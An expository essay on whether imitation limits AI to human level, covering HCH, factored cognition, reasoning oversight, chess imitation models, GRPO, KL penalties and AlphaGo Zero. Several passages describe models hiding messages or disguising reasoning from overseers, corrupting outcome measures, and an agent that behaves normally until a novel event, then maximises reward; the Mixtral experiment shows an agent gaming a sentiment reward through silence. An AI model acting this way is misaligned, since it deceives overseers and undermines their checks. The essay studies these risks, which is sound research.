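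Suppose Hugh has an hour to advise a city on whether to build a bridge. He asks the machine ten questions, including how much traffic the bridge would carry and what it would cost to maintain. A copy of Hugh answers each question, and each copy also has an hour and can ask ten questions of its own. With six levels of copies below Hugh, the answer draws on 1,111,111 hours of work, or more than 550 working years, though no copy has to do anything that Hugh couldn't do in an hour.

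The builders copy a person's way of answering questions. Adding copies is meant to raise the limit on what the system can do, while the kind of reasoning in each copy stays the same. The system is safe only if each copy is accurate and Hugh is good at dividing questions and judging the answers he gets back.

Nobody can build an endless tree of copies, so iterated amplification, the training scheme Christiano proposed to approximate HCH, builds the tree up in stages. The first model learns to imitate the answers Hugh gives without help. Hugh then answers harder questions by consulting several copies of that model, and a second model learns to reproduce those answers. Hugh uses the second model in the next round. If every model were a perfect copy, each round would add one level to the tree, but real models make errors, and later rounds can build on those errors. The bridge example has more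 than a million copies, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 11,000 wrong answers, and the copies would need to catch one another's mistakes.

HCH is defined as giving the answer that Hugh would give when he consults HCH, but a reader pointed out that more than one set of answers may meet this condition. If Hugh always passes his question to the machine and repeats its reply, any answer would fit. A tree of finite depth doesn't have this problem, because the copies at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves.

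It's less clear that a million human-like parts add up to human-like reasoning. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls the arrangement its author's best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one. Hugh could act as a clerk and follow written rules, and a large enough tree of clerks could carry out almost any computation, including the exhaustive chess search that no person would use. A person would perform every step, but the whole would not resemble human thought. If Hugh instead uses his own judgment throughout, the tree contains many hours of his thinking but no thinking better than his. That may be enough for bridge planning, but it may not be for a problem that requires somebody to learn a subject for years before having the right idea, since no copy works for longer than an hour.

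Christiano also described what people give up if they insist on reasoning they can follow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They could approve the design and see whether it turns out well, but then they would be judging the AI by outcomes. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently lose many of the things the AI could do for them.

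### Making the steps visible

The research organisation Ought tried to build working software that used this kind of decomposition. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained why Ought wanted builders to judge a system's reasoning steps and not just its results. They gave most of the credit for the underlying ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who led the comparison of imitation and reward on school mathematics.

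Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for breaking a long task into short tasks that each make sense on their own. Suppose a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. One step clarifies the question, and another searches for papers. For each paper, further steps check whether it describes a randomised trial, whether its participants resemble her, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. The system discards papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, it broadens the question and searches again. People can demonstrate each step, or judge a model's attempts at it, without knowing whether the supplements work.

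Such a system copies how people do the small tasks. It limits how much work is hidden, but it needn't limit ability, since a model might check papers far more accurately than a person does. The limit on hidden work depends on people being able to break the task down and understand what each part contributes.

Ought's practical reason for judging the process was that many important tasks have no outcome to learn from. For example, developers training a model to forecast a policy's effects over thirty years can't wait thirty years to score its forecasts. Ought pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, even though they had never launched one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

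The safety argument is that any measurable outcome only approximates what people want. For a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the job well. If builders choose each part because they understand its role, nothing in the training rewards corrupting the measurement. Ought called this "safety by construction", which seems too strong. Each part may be a neural network, and Ought acknowledged that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets their inner layers to whatever makes the whole network work. Dividing a system into separate parts therefore makes the unexamined pieces smaller but does not remove them.

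Dividing a system into parts isn't enough either. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go without human data, has separate networks for representing the current position, predicting the next one, and proposing moves. But because its developers trained all three together to win games, the network that predicts the next position need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of the board. Similarly, if developers adjusted every step of the literature review together to produce summaries that users rate highly, the step labelled as a check for bias might start to favour papers with optimistic conclusions.

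Ought expected strong pressure to train all of a system's parts together, because doing so can almost always improve the system on any one measure. Structured systems for vision and language had already lost to networks trained as a whole. Ought hoped that an established process-based system might protect itself by having one part review proposed changes and reject those that made another part's role unclear. A reader doubted this, because the people maintaining the system would face the same pressure and have little reason to add such a reviewer. The reader thought cost was a better reason for hope, since many products can share a general-purpose part. That could explain why parts stay separate, but it wouldn't ensure that anybody understands them.

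Some of Ought's intermediate designs combine the two approaches. For example, Ought suggested a business adviser that imitates actions people judge to be good before seeing the results, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among several that look about equally good. This design is close to a quantilizer, and a similar bound would apply if the adviser chose from only a few human-like options.

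Tamera Lanham proposed a looser version, called externalized reasoning oversight, in August 2022. The developer prompts a pretrained model to write out its reasoning and checks it for deception, attempts to gain power, or other thinking that people would reject. The model copies the language people use to explain themselves. The design doesn't limit the model's ability, only what it can do without the overseer noticing.

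Lanham set three conditions: researchers need tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and a reliable way to review the text. By authentic, she meant roughly that objectionable reasoning couldn't go undetected. Researchers could test for this by editing the chain of thought. If the model has written that a patient is allergic to penicillin, a researcher can change "penicillin" to "aspirin" and see whether the recommended drug changes. If the recommendation stays the same whatever the text says, the text probably had little influence on it.

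Lanham suggested using networks with fewer layers to make models' written reasoning more authentic. A shallower network can do less sequential computation before it writes each word, so it may have to put more of its reasoning into the text. Having fewer layers could make the model perform worse, but Lanham hoped that the extra written steps would compensate.

Once the reasoning is authentic, an automated reviewer could block any action whose reasoning it finds objectionable. Developers could also train the model to produce reasoning that people approve of, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to disguise its reasoning or hide messages in the text. Two years before o1, a reader raised a related worry that rewarding correct conclusions could push the written reasoning away from ordinary language as the model packs more information into each word.

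Ought's approach can limit what the model sees at each step, a protection that Lanham's lacks. In a normal chain of thought, the model can see the whole problem at every step. Under factored cognition, a model checking whether a trial was randomised can be given only the relevant paragraph, without the name of the supplement or the purpose of the review. It would be hard for the model to pursue a hidden plan about the wider task during that step. However, it would also miss anything important outside the paragraph, which a good human reviewer sometimes notices.

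A human-like system seems to satisfy all three premises at once, but none of these designs needs them all. The two with mathematical guarantees don't require anyone to read the system's reasoning. In the designs that do depend on reading it, the system's ability doesn't have to stay near human level.

| Design | Does ability have to stay near human level? | Does it have to reason in a human way? | Does a person have to be able to inspect the reasoning? |
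|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Partly, since the guarantee weakens as selection gets stricter | No, only its options have to be human-like | No |
| Online imitation | Yes, since the aim is to match the demonstrator | No, only its choices have to match | No |
| HCH and iterated amplification | No, ability is meant to rise | Yes, within each copy | Partly, since Hugh has to judge the answers he receives |
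| Factored cognition with process supervision | No | Partly, since the division into steps has to make sense to people | Yes, at the level of the steps |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | No | Only enough for an overseer to recognise bad reasoning | Yes, and the text has to be faithful |

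## Does copying people keep a system at human level?

Two arguments suggest that a system that only imitates people will stay at or below their level, but each holds only under certain conditions. The first is that a perfect copy can't do better than its demonstrators because it does what they do. The second is that an imperfect copy should do worse because it makes mistakes they wouldn't. Chess is a good place to see what happens when those conditions fail, because researchers can measure both how well a system plays and how closely it copies people.

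### Perfect and imperfect copies

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect copy of several experts can't outscore the best of them if each expert is equally likely to answer any given question. With unlimited data, the model that best fits the experts' answers gives each answer with a probability equal to the average of theirs. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest. If one clerk fills in 90% of forms correctly, another 80% and another 70%, a perfect copy of all three gets 80% right.

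For imperfect copies, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the copy departs from the demonstrator's choice, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

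expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the copy having T chances to make its first mistake. The other comes from the fact that this mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

Suppose a robot learns to lay a row of alternating red and blue tiles by copying a tiler. It looks at the last tile and lays the other colour, but gets this wrong 1% of the time. If the tiler replaced each wrong tile before the robot went on, the robot would make one mistake per 100 tiles on average. Without these corrections, a single mistake puts every later tile in the wrong colour until another mistake restores the pattern. A formula that Ross and colleagues give for such sequences yields an average of about 0.5 wrong tiles in a row of ten and about 29 in a row of 100.

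This limits how much worse than the demonstrator a copy can be, but it doesn't stop the copy from being better. It also gives little assurance that the copy will behave like a human. When an imitation-trained car drifts onto the verge, where none of the drivers it copied ever went, nothing in its data shows what a person would do next. It will probably drive badly, perhaps in a way no person would.

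Builders can also reduce compounding error. Ross and colleagues let the copy act, asked the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, added her answers to the data and trained again. With this method, the copy's shortfall from the expert's performance grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over afterwards. A driver can usually steer back onto the road within seconds, so u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If the car has gone over a cliff, she can't recover, so u may be as large as T, and the shortfall can again grow with the square of the drive's length. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. So compounding error holds some copies below human level, but how far below depends on the task and on how builders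 collect their data.

### Is predicting a person harder than being one?

The best-known argument against a human-level cap is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. It starts from the fact that pretraining scores a model on predicting the exact word that came next, so writing something plausible isn't enough.

His next premise is that some text is harder to predict than to write. He imagines a web page where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8633 to get the primes. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still produce the line easily, but nobody knows a practical way to predict the primes from their product.

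Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what happened, but a model predicting that section would have to predict the experiment's outcome. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires some understanding of that person.

So a model that reaches human level still has room to improve at the training task. Yudkowsky also says the task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

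The main reply is that a model may not acquire every ability its training task demands. A network that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over plausible digits and continue to score badly on lines that require factoring them. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models obviously won't predict such lines when the primes are large. What a network learns depends on its size, design and training, and the best score possible in principle is a poor guide to it. One reader compared the task to predicting the signals from one's own retina, which people do far from perfectly and only well enough to get by.

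Another reader pointed out that almost every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, leaves room to perform above human level, and Yudkowsky accepted this as what he had meant. Read this way, the argument refutes the claim that human text must limit a model to human level because humans wrote it. It doesn't establish how far above that level any model will get, and it only weakly supports the further claim about how models think.

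A model's predictive ability also differs from its behaviour. If it predicts that a weak chess player will blunder and then plays as that player, it will blunder too. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who accurately portrays someone's errors without being equally prone to error herself. Imitation could therefore keep a system's behaviour at human level while the network behind it is capable of more.

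### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also do better than the people it copies without any hidden ability, because it copies many of them. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With a large enough group of such people, the majority would almost always be right.

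A perfect copy of this crowd would still be right only 70% of the time. Developers can change that with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most probable answers. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which for this crowd is the right one, so its accuracy rises from 70% to nearly 100% without further training. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, and prove that it also works on a single expert whose mistakes are random.

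Majority voting doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If nobody understands a question, the most common answer may be a common mistake. Suppose everyone has the same misconception about a fifth of the questions and always gets those wrong. On the other questions each person is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of three is now right 76.6% of the time, and even a very large crowd can't exceed 80%. People share textbooks, teachers and intuitions, so real crowds are probably closer to this case.

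### What happened in chess

Chess sites give each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 500 points above should score about 95%, counting a draw as half a win. On Lichess, a free site that publishes its games, the mean rating in 2020 was 1525, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). The paper presents Maia, a set of chess programs trained to predict the move a person would play rather than find the best one. Maia uses a network that takes the position and its recent history and assigns each move a probability, without looking ahead.

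Maia had nine versions, one for each band of 100 points from 1100 to 1900. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, trained each version on 12 million games between players in its band. The group then tested every version on new games from all nine bands, leaving out opening moves and hurried moves. Maia predicted the exact human move between 46% and 52% of the time, and each version did best on players near its own level. Even when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

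Handicapping a strong program didn't have the same effect. When CSSLab limited how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could look, the engine matched human moves only 35–40% of the time. Even the version that looked just one move ahead predicted the moves of players rated 1900 more accurately than those of players rated 1100.

Maia copies its players' moves fairly well, but Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the rating band it learned from. They compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. That version's Lichess profile has shown ratings well above 1100: 1432 in blitz (games of a few minutes), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, the slowest format.

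The effect seems to reverse at the top of the range. The version trained on 1900-rated players has had a blitz rating of 1611 on Lichess, almost 300 points below its demonstrators. The two groups of demonstrators were 800 points apart, but their copies were only 179 points apart in blitz. These are single readings that depend on who chooses to play the bots, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But the pattern makes sense, because averaging removes many of the individual mistakes that weak players make. Strong players also rely on calculating ahead, which a record of their moves doesn't include.

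*Transcendence* tested the averaging effect directly. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and made three training sets by excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter network on each set to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The networks received no board positions, rules or player ratings. Each network then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

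At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The gain disappeared at higher temperatures, which is consistent with the proof about perfect copies.

In games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This unevenness fits the idea of a player who does reasonably well until one bad blunder. The network chose Stockfish's best move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

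The network limited to 1500-rated players did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions common enough to compare, players' move choices varied most in the set capped at 1000, less in the 1300 set, and least in the 1500 set. If a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, voting removes those mistakes. But 1500-rated players may all lack some ideas that 2000-rated players have, and voting would not supply them.

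This is plausible, but the evidence is only three data sets and a measure of diversity that leaves out most of the middle of the game. A simpler explanation would also fit all three results: a network of this size, playing without a board or any lookahead, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500 whoever it learns from. Either way, the experiment shows that a system trained by imitation can outperform everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues say only that imitation removes errors, and they claim no evidence that it finds solutions a human expert couldn't.

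A small amount of search helps a program trained to imitate people match stronger players. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times and results. One version used those predictions to explore about 50 possible continuations per move on average, and more where it predicted a person would think longer. Versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, the version with this adaptive search was within 49 rating points of their strength on average. It could compete with players rated 2500, which is higher than 99.6% of Lichess players. The versions without search matched their opponents much less closely. Allie learned chess entirely from human games, but its strength also depended on how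 much computation its builders gave it for search.

Maia-3, the latest Maia, is a concrete example of Yudkowsky's actress. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Chessformer* as a single family of models that takes both players' ratings as an input. Its largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search and 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test positions. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, its engine can now target any rating from 600 to 2600. Someone who tested such a network only at 600 would conclude that it plays like a beginner, but it would play better at a higher setting. Maia-3's limit comes from the players it copies, not from its network design. When Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on games that a superhuman engine had played against itself, it strengthened that engine by more than 100 points.

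### Breadth, speed and numbers

The proof that a perfect copy can't beat its best demonstrator assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people mostly write about what they know. If doctors write the medical pages on the web and lawyers write the legal ones, a perfect copy answers both kinds of question at a professional level, which almost no one can do.

Low temperature produces the same breadth even when people answer questions outside their field. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer questions with four options, half of them medical and half legal. Each is always right in their own field and guesses at random in the other, so each is right 62.5% of the time. Averaged across the two people, the correct answer to any question has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong one has 12.5%. A perfect copy of the pair is therefore also right 62.5% of the time,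 but a copy that always gives the most probable answer is right every time, in both fields. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their proof covers answering each expert's questions as well as that expert would. It doesn't cover connecting a medical fact to a legal one in a way that neither professional would, and they say that reasoning or combining knowledge would need a different theory.

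Imitation doesn't limit speed, because the data usually record what people produced and not how long they took. As Yudkowsky notes, someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation for each word. A model that learns to do this well has the person's ability at a much higher speed. If the task needs the hour of work and the network can't find a shorter way to do it, the model's output will be worse than the person's.

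Running many copies of a model increases output more reliably than quality. A thousand copies of a bookkeeping model can check a thousand sets of accounts, but if they all vote on one difficult entry, they are prone to the same mistakes. Their answers would be almost identical at a temperature near 0, and voting at a higher temperature mostly recovers the answer that one copy would give at a low temperature. More copies improve the best answer substantially when there is a way to test their attempts, as in the programming contest where o1 did better with 10,000 submissions.

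### A different limit for each task

Imitation limits a system, but the limit varies by task and can be above or below the level of the people it copies. Suppose a firm trains a model on the records of its 200 accountants. Each accountant occasionally misses duplicate invoices, but they miss different ones, so at a low temperature the model may find more duplicates than any of them. They have all misread the same new tax rule, so the model misreads it too. Closing the year's books takes 500 steps, and the records contain few examples of anyone recovering from an early wrong entry, so the model may do worse than a trainee at that task.

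Nobody chose these limits, and the firm couldn't work them out from the training data without knowing which mistakes its accountants share. It would have to test the model on each task, and repeat the tests after changing the temperature, the amount of search or the instructions about whom to imitate, since any of these can change the model's behavior without further training.

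## How does reinforcement learning take a model past its demonstrators?

Written as formulas, the objectives of imitation and reward show how a model can pass the people it learned from. Let x be a question, such as the one about Beth's cookies, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model answers it with the solution y. If a person wrote the solution y*, imitation adjusts the model's weights to

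maximise log π(y* | x).

This is the next-token objective again, because the logarithm of a solution's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Outcome-based reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to

maximise the average of R(x, y) over solutions y that the model itself writes.

Here R is the reward, which might be 1 for a solution that ends in 6 and 0 for any other. The demonstrator's solution y* appears only in the first formula. For the second, people supply the question and a way to score the answer.

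Any model that gets every answer right does equally well by the second formula, even if it reasons as no person does.

### Eight attempts at one problem

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, and the algorithm compares each with the rest of the group.

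Suppose the model makes eight attempts at Beth's problem and two of them reach 6. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct attempt and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight had been correct or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

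This method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. When the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12 masks, the method would have made the false step more likely along with the sound ones.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished solution will earn. That network is usually about as large as the model, and the prediction is hard when only the final answer earns a reward. GRPO replaces the network with the group's average reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts in the group.

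To be reinforced, an attempt has to beat the model's own current average, which rises as the model improves. While an imitator has nothing more to learn once it matches its demonstrators, a rewarded model keeps learning as long as some of its attempts succeed and others fail, even after it passes human level.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set factor, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. This affects how fast the model learns more than what it eventually learns, since the next batch starts from the updated model.

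### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from a reference model. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reference is typically the base model or a version fine-tuned on examples. Both kinds of reference model learned by imitation, so the penalty looks like a way to keep the model being trained near human behaviour.

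The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the outputs the model writes and averages log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same output. The result is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the model writes things the reference would rarely write. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Training then maximises

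average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under this objective in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a constant λ to enforce that and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

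Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reaches the same formula by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

Suppose the reference model gets a problem right 1% of the time, the reward for a right answer is 1, and β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of right answers by exp(10), or about 22,026, and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. Right answers then have a weight of 0.01 × 22,026 = 220.26, compared with 0.99 for wrong ones, so the model is right about 220.26 / 221.25 = 99.55% of the time. The penalty for this change is about 0.46, less than half of the 0.99 gain in reward.

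The penalty by itself therefore doesn't keep the model's ability at the reference model's level. A developer could keep it there with a larger β. The same model would be right 60% of the time at β = 0.2, and only 2.7% at β = 1. But a penalty that strong would also prevent most of the improvement the developer wanted from reward training.

The penalty partly preserves the reference model's habits. Among solutions that earn the same reward, the formula keeps the original proportions. If the reference wrote the three-step cookie solution nine times as often as the batch-by-batch one, the best penalised model would too. This protection weakens when a strange method works better than a familiar one. Suppose the reference uses a humanlike method in 90% of its attempts and an odd method in the other 10%, but the humanlike method succeeds only 10% of the time and the odd one 90%. Successes with each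 method then make up 9% of all attempts, so at β = 0.1 the trained model would use the two about equally, and the odd method's share would rise from 10% to about half despite the penalty.

In practice, the tie to human text can be even looser. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but without the rescaling, raising a probability from 1% to near certainty at that β would incur a penalty of less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so for most of the run the penalty kept R1-Zero close to a recent version of itself rather than to the base model. Some researchers drop the penalty altogether, as in the version of GRPO in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

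### When the reference is only a copy

A cautious developer could keep the original reference model and strictly limit the KL divergence from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even this may not keep a capable agent's behaviour close to that of the people the reference model imitates, because the model only approximates them.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its terms. Imitation training makes the model give some probability to everything people do, and the penalty then limits the agent to what the model might do. Suppose an office clerk would never delete the customer database. A model trained on her records can't completely rule it out, and gives it a probability of 1 in 200. An agent that matches the model exactly, including this probability, has a divergence of zero from the model, and the clerk's own divergence from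 the model is tiny. But the agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because it sometimes deletes the database and she never would.

Their main theorem concerns new situations. Suppose the clerk's records contain no email in Icelandic, and then one arrives. One theory is that she carries on as usual, and another is that she behaves normally until the first Icelandic email and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The second theory is absurd, but it fits the records equally well, so an ideal imitator can give it less weight only because it is more complicated. If it takes 20 more bits to write as a computer program, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first theory's weight. An agent that acts on the second theory then incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, after which it can pursue reward with almost no further penalty.

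More data doesn't solve the problem, because the limit in the theorem doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data does use up the simple unprecedented events, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one, which needs a longer description. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable theory, gives shorter ones more weight, and cannot be run on a real computer. The danger also depends on the reward being an imperfect measure of what people want, on near-maximal reward being harmful, and on the agent being clever enough to find a strategy that earns it. The theorem proves only that such a strategy exists within the limit. Cohen and colleagues call the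 imitator unrealistic, but reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who build ever more careful systems.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The reference was Mixtral's base model, and the agent was designed so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

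With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early, to start the silence. Continuing it used little, since a language model predicts another empty turn after a run of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

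A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behaviour that the reference model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people the model had copied. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent.

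The experiment consisted of a handful of runs on one artificial task, and a teacher that stays silent isn't more able than one that talks. It also doesn't test the theory's claim that high-reward strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple anyway. But it is good evidence that a model can behave in a way that people don't while staying close to an imitation of people, as measured by the usual penalty.

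Cohen and colleagues suggest instead using as the reference an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help. If the hypotheses it considers include the true one about her behavior, this imitator never overestimates how likely she is to do something, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of her. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Such a reference would keep the agent from doing things the demonstrator never does, but it wouldn't cap the agent's ability. If she solves a problem 1% of the time, the agent could solve it nearly every time and still be within 10 nats of her. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance.

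### Go without human games

The clearest case of a system passing its human demonstrators is DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned by imitating human experts' moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games.

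AlphaGo Zero used one network, which took a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, a search guided by the network explored 1,600 continuations and usually selected a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program played whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the winner of each game, and the improved network guided the next searches.

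The network was therefore still copying a demonstrator, but that demonstrator was its own search, which improved whenever the network did. The only outside feedback was the result of each game under the rules.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. That version had learned from human games, but it also differed in other ways, including its older network design. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, though it began with human games and had some handmade features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

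Silver and colleagues also trained a network solely to predict human moves, using the same design as the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days. On positions from professional games, it predicted the move played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero played much better, and overtook the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero's style differed only partly from that of professionals, whose moves it still matched about half the time. The larger version was stronger, yet it matched them more often, at 51.3%. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play, then came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early, much later in its training.

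Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search during play. In DeepMind's tournament ratings, the larger version of the program reached 5,185, but its network alone, without looking ahead, reached 3,055, slightly below the first published AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That seems right for Go, but the program also had a perfect simulator of the game and could easily play millions of times.

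### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero was the nearest equivalent for language models. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual fine-tuning on written demonstrations. It used a short template that had the model write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to following this format.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Simple rules checked the final answers to mathematics questions, and test cases checked programs. The attempts grew longer as training went on, and scores jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

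On the 2024 AIME papers, R1-Zero's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on graduate-level science questions and did better than about 80% of human contestants on the programming site Codeforces. These figures are from the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, and the January preprint gave different scores.

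R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no demonstrations, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its demonstrators weren't all human. DeepSeek thinks this earlier training let the model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

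R1-Zero is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that reinforcement learning can take a model past human experts, because some of the people who write AIME solutions online would get nearly every problem right. But training on reward did raise the same network's scores far above the level it had reached by imitating those people. Researchers dispute whether such training adds new abilities or makes rare successes common. The freedom to depart from human solutions also made R1-Zero's output harder to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

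### A check and a first success

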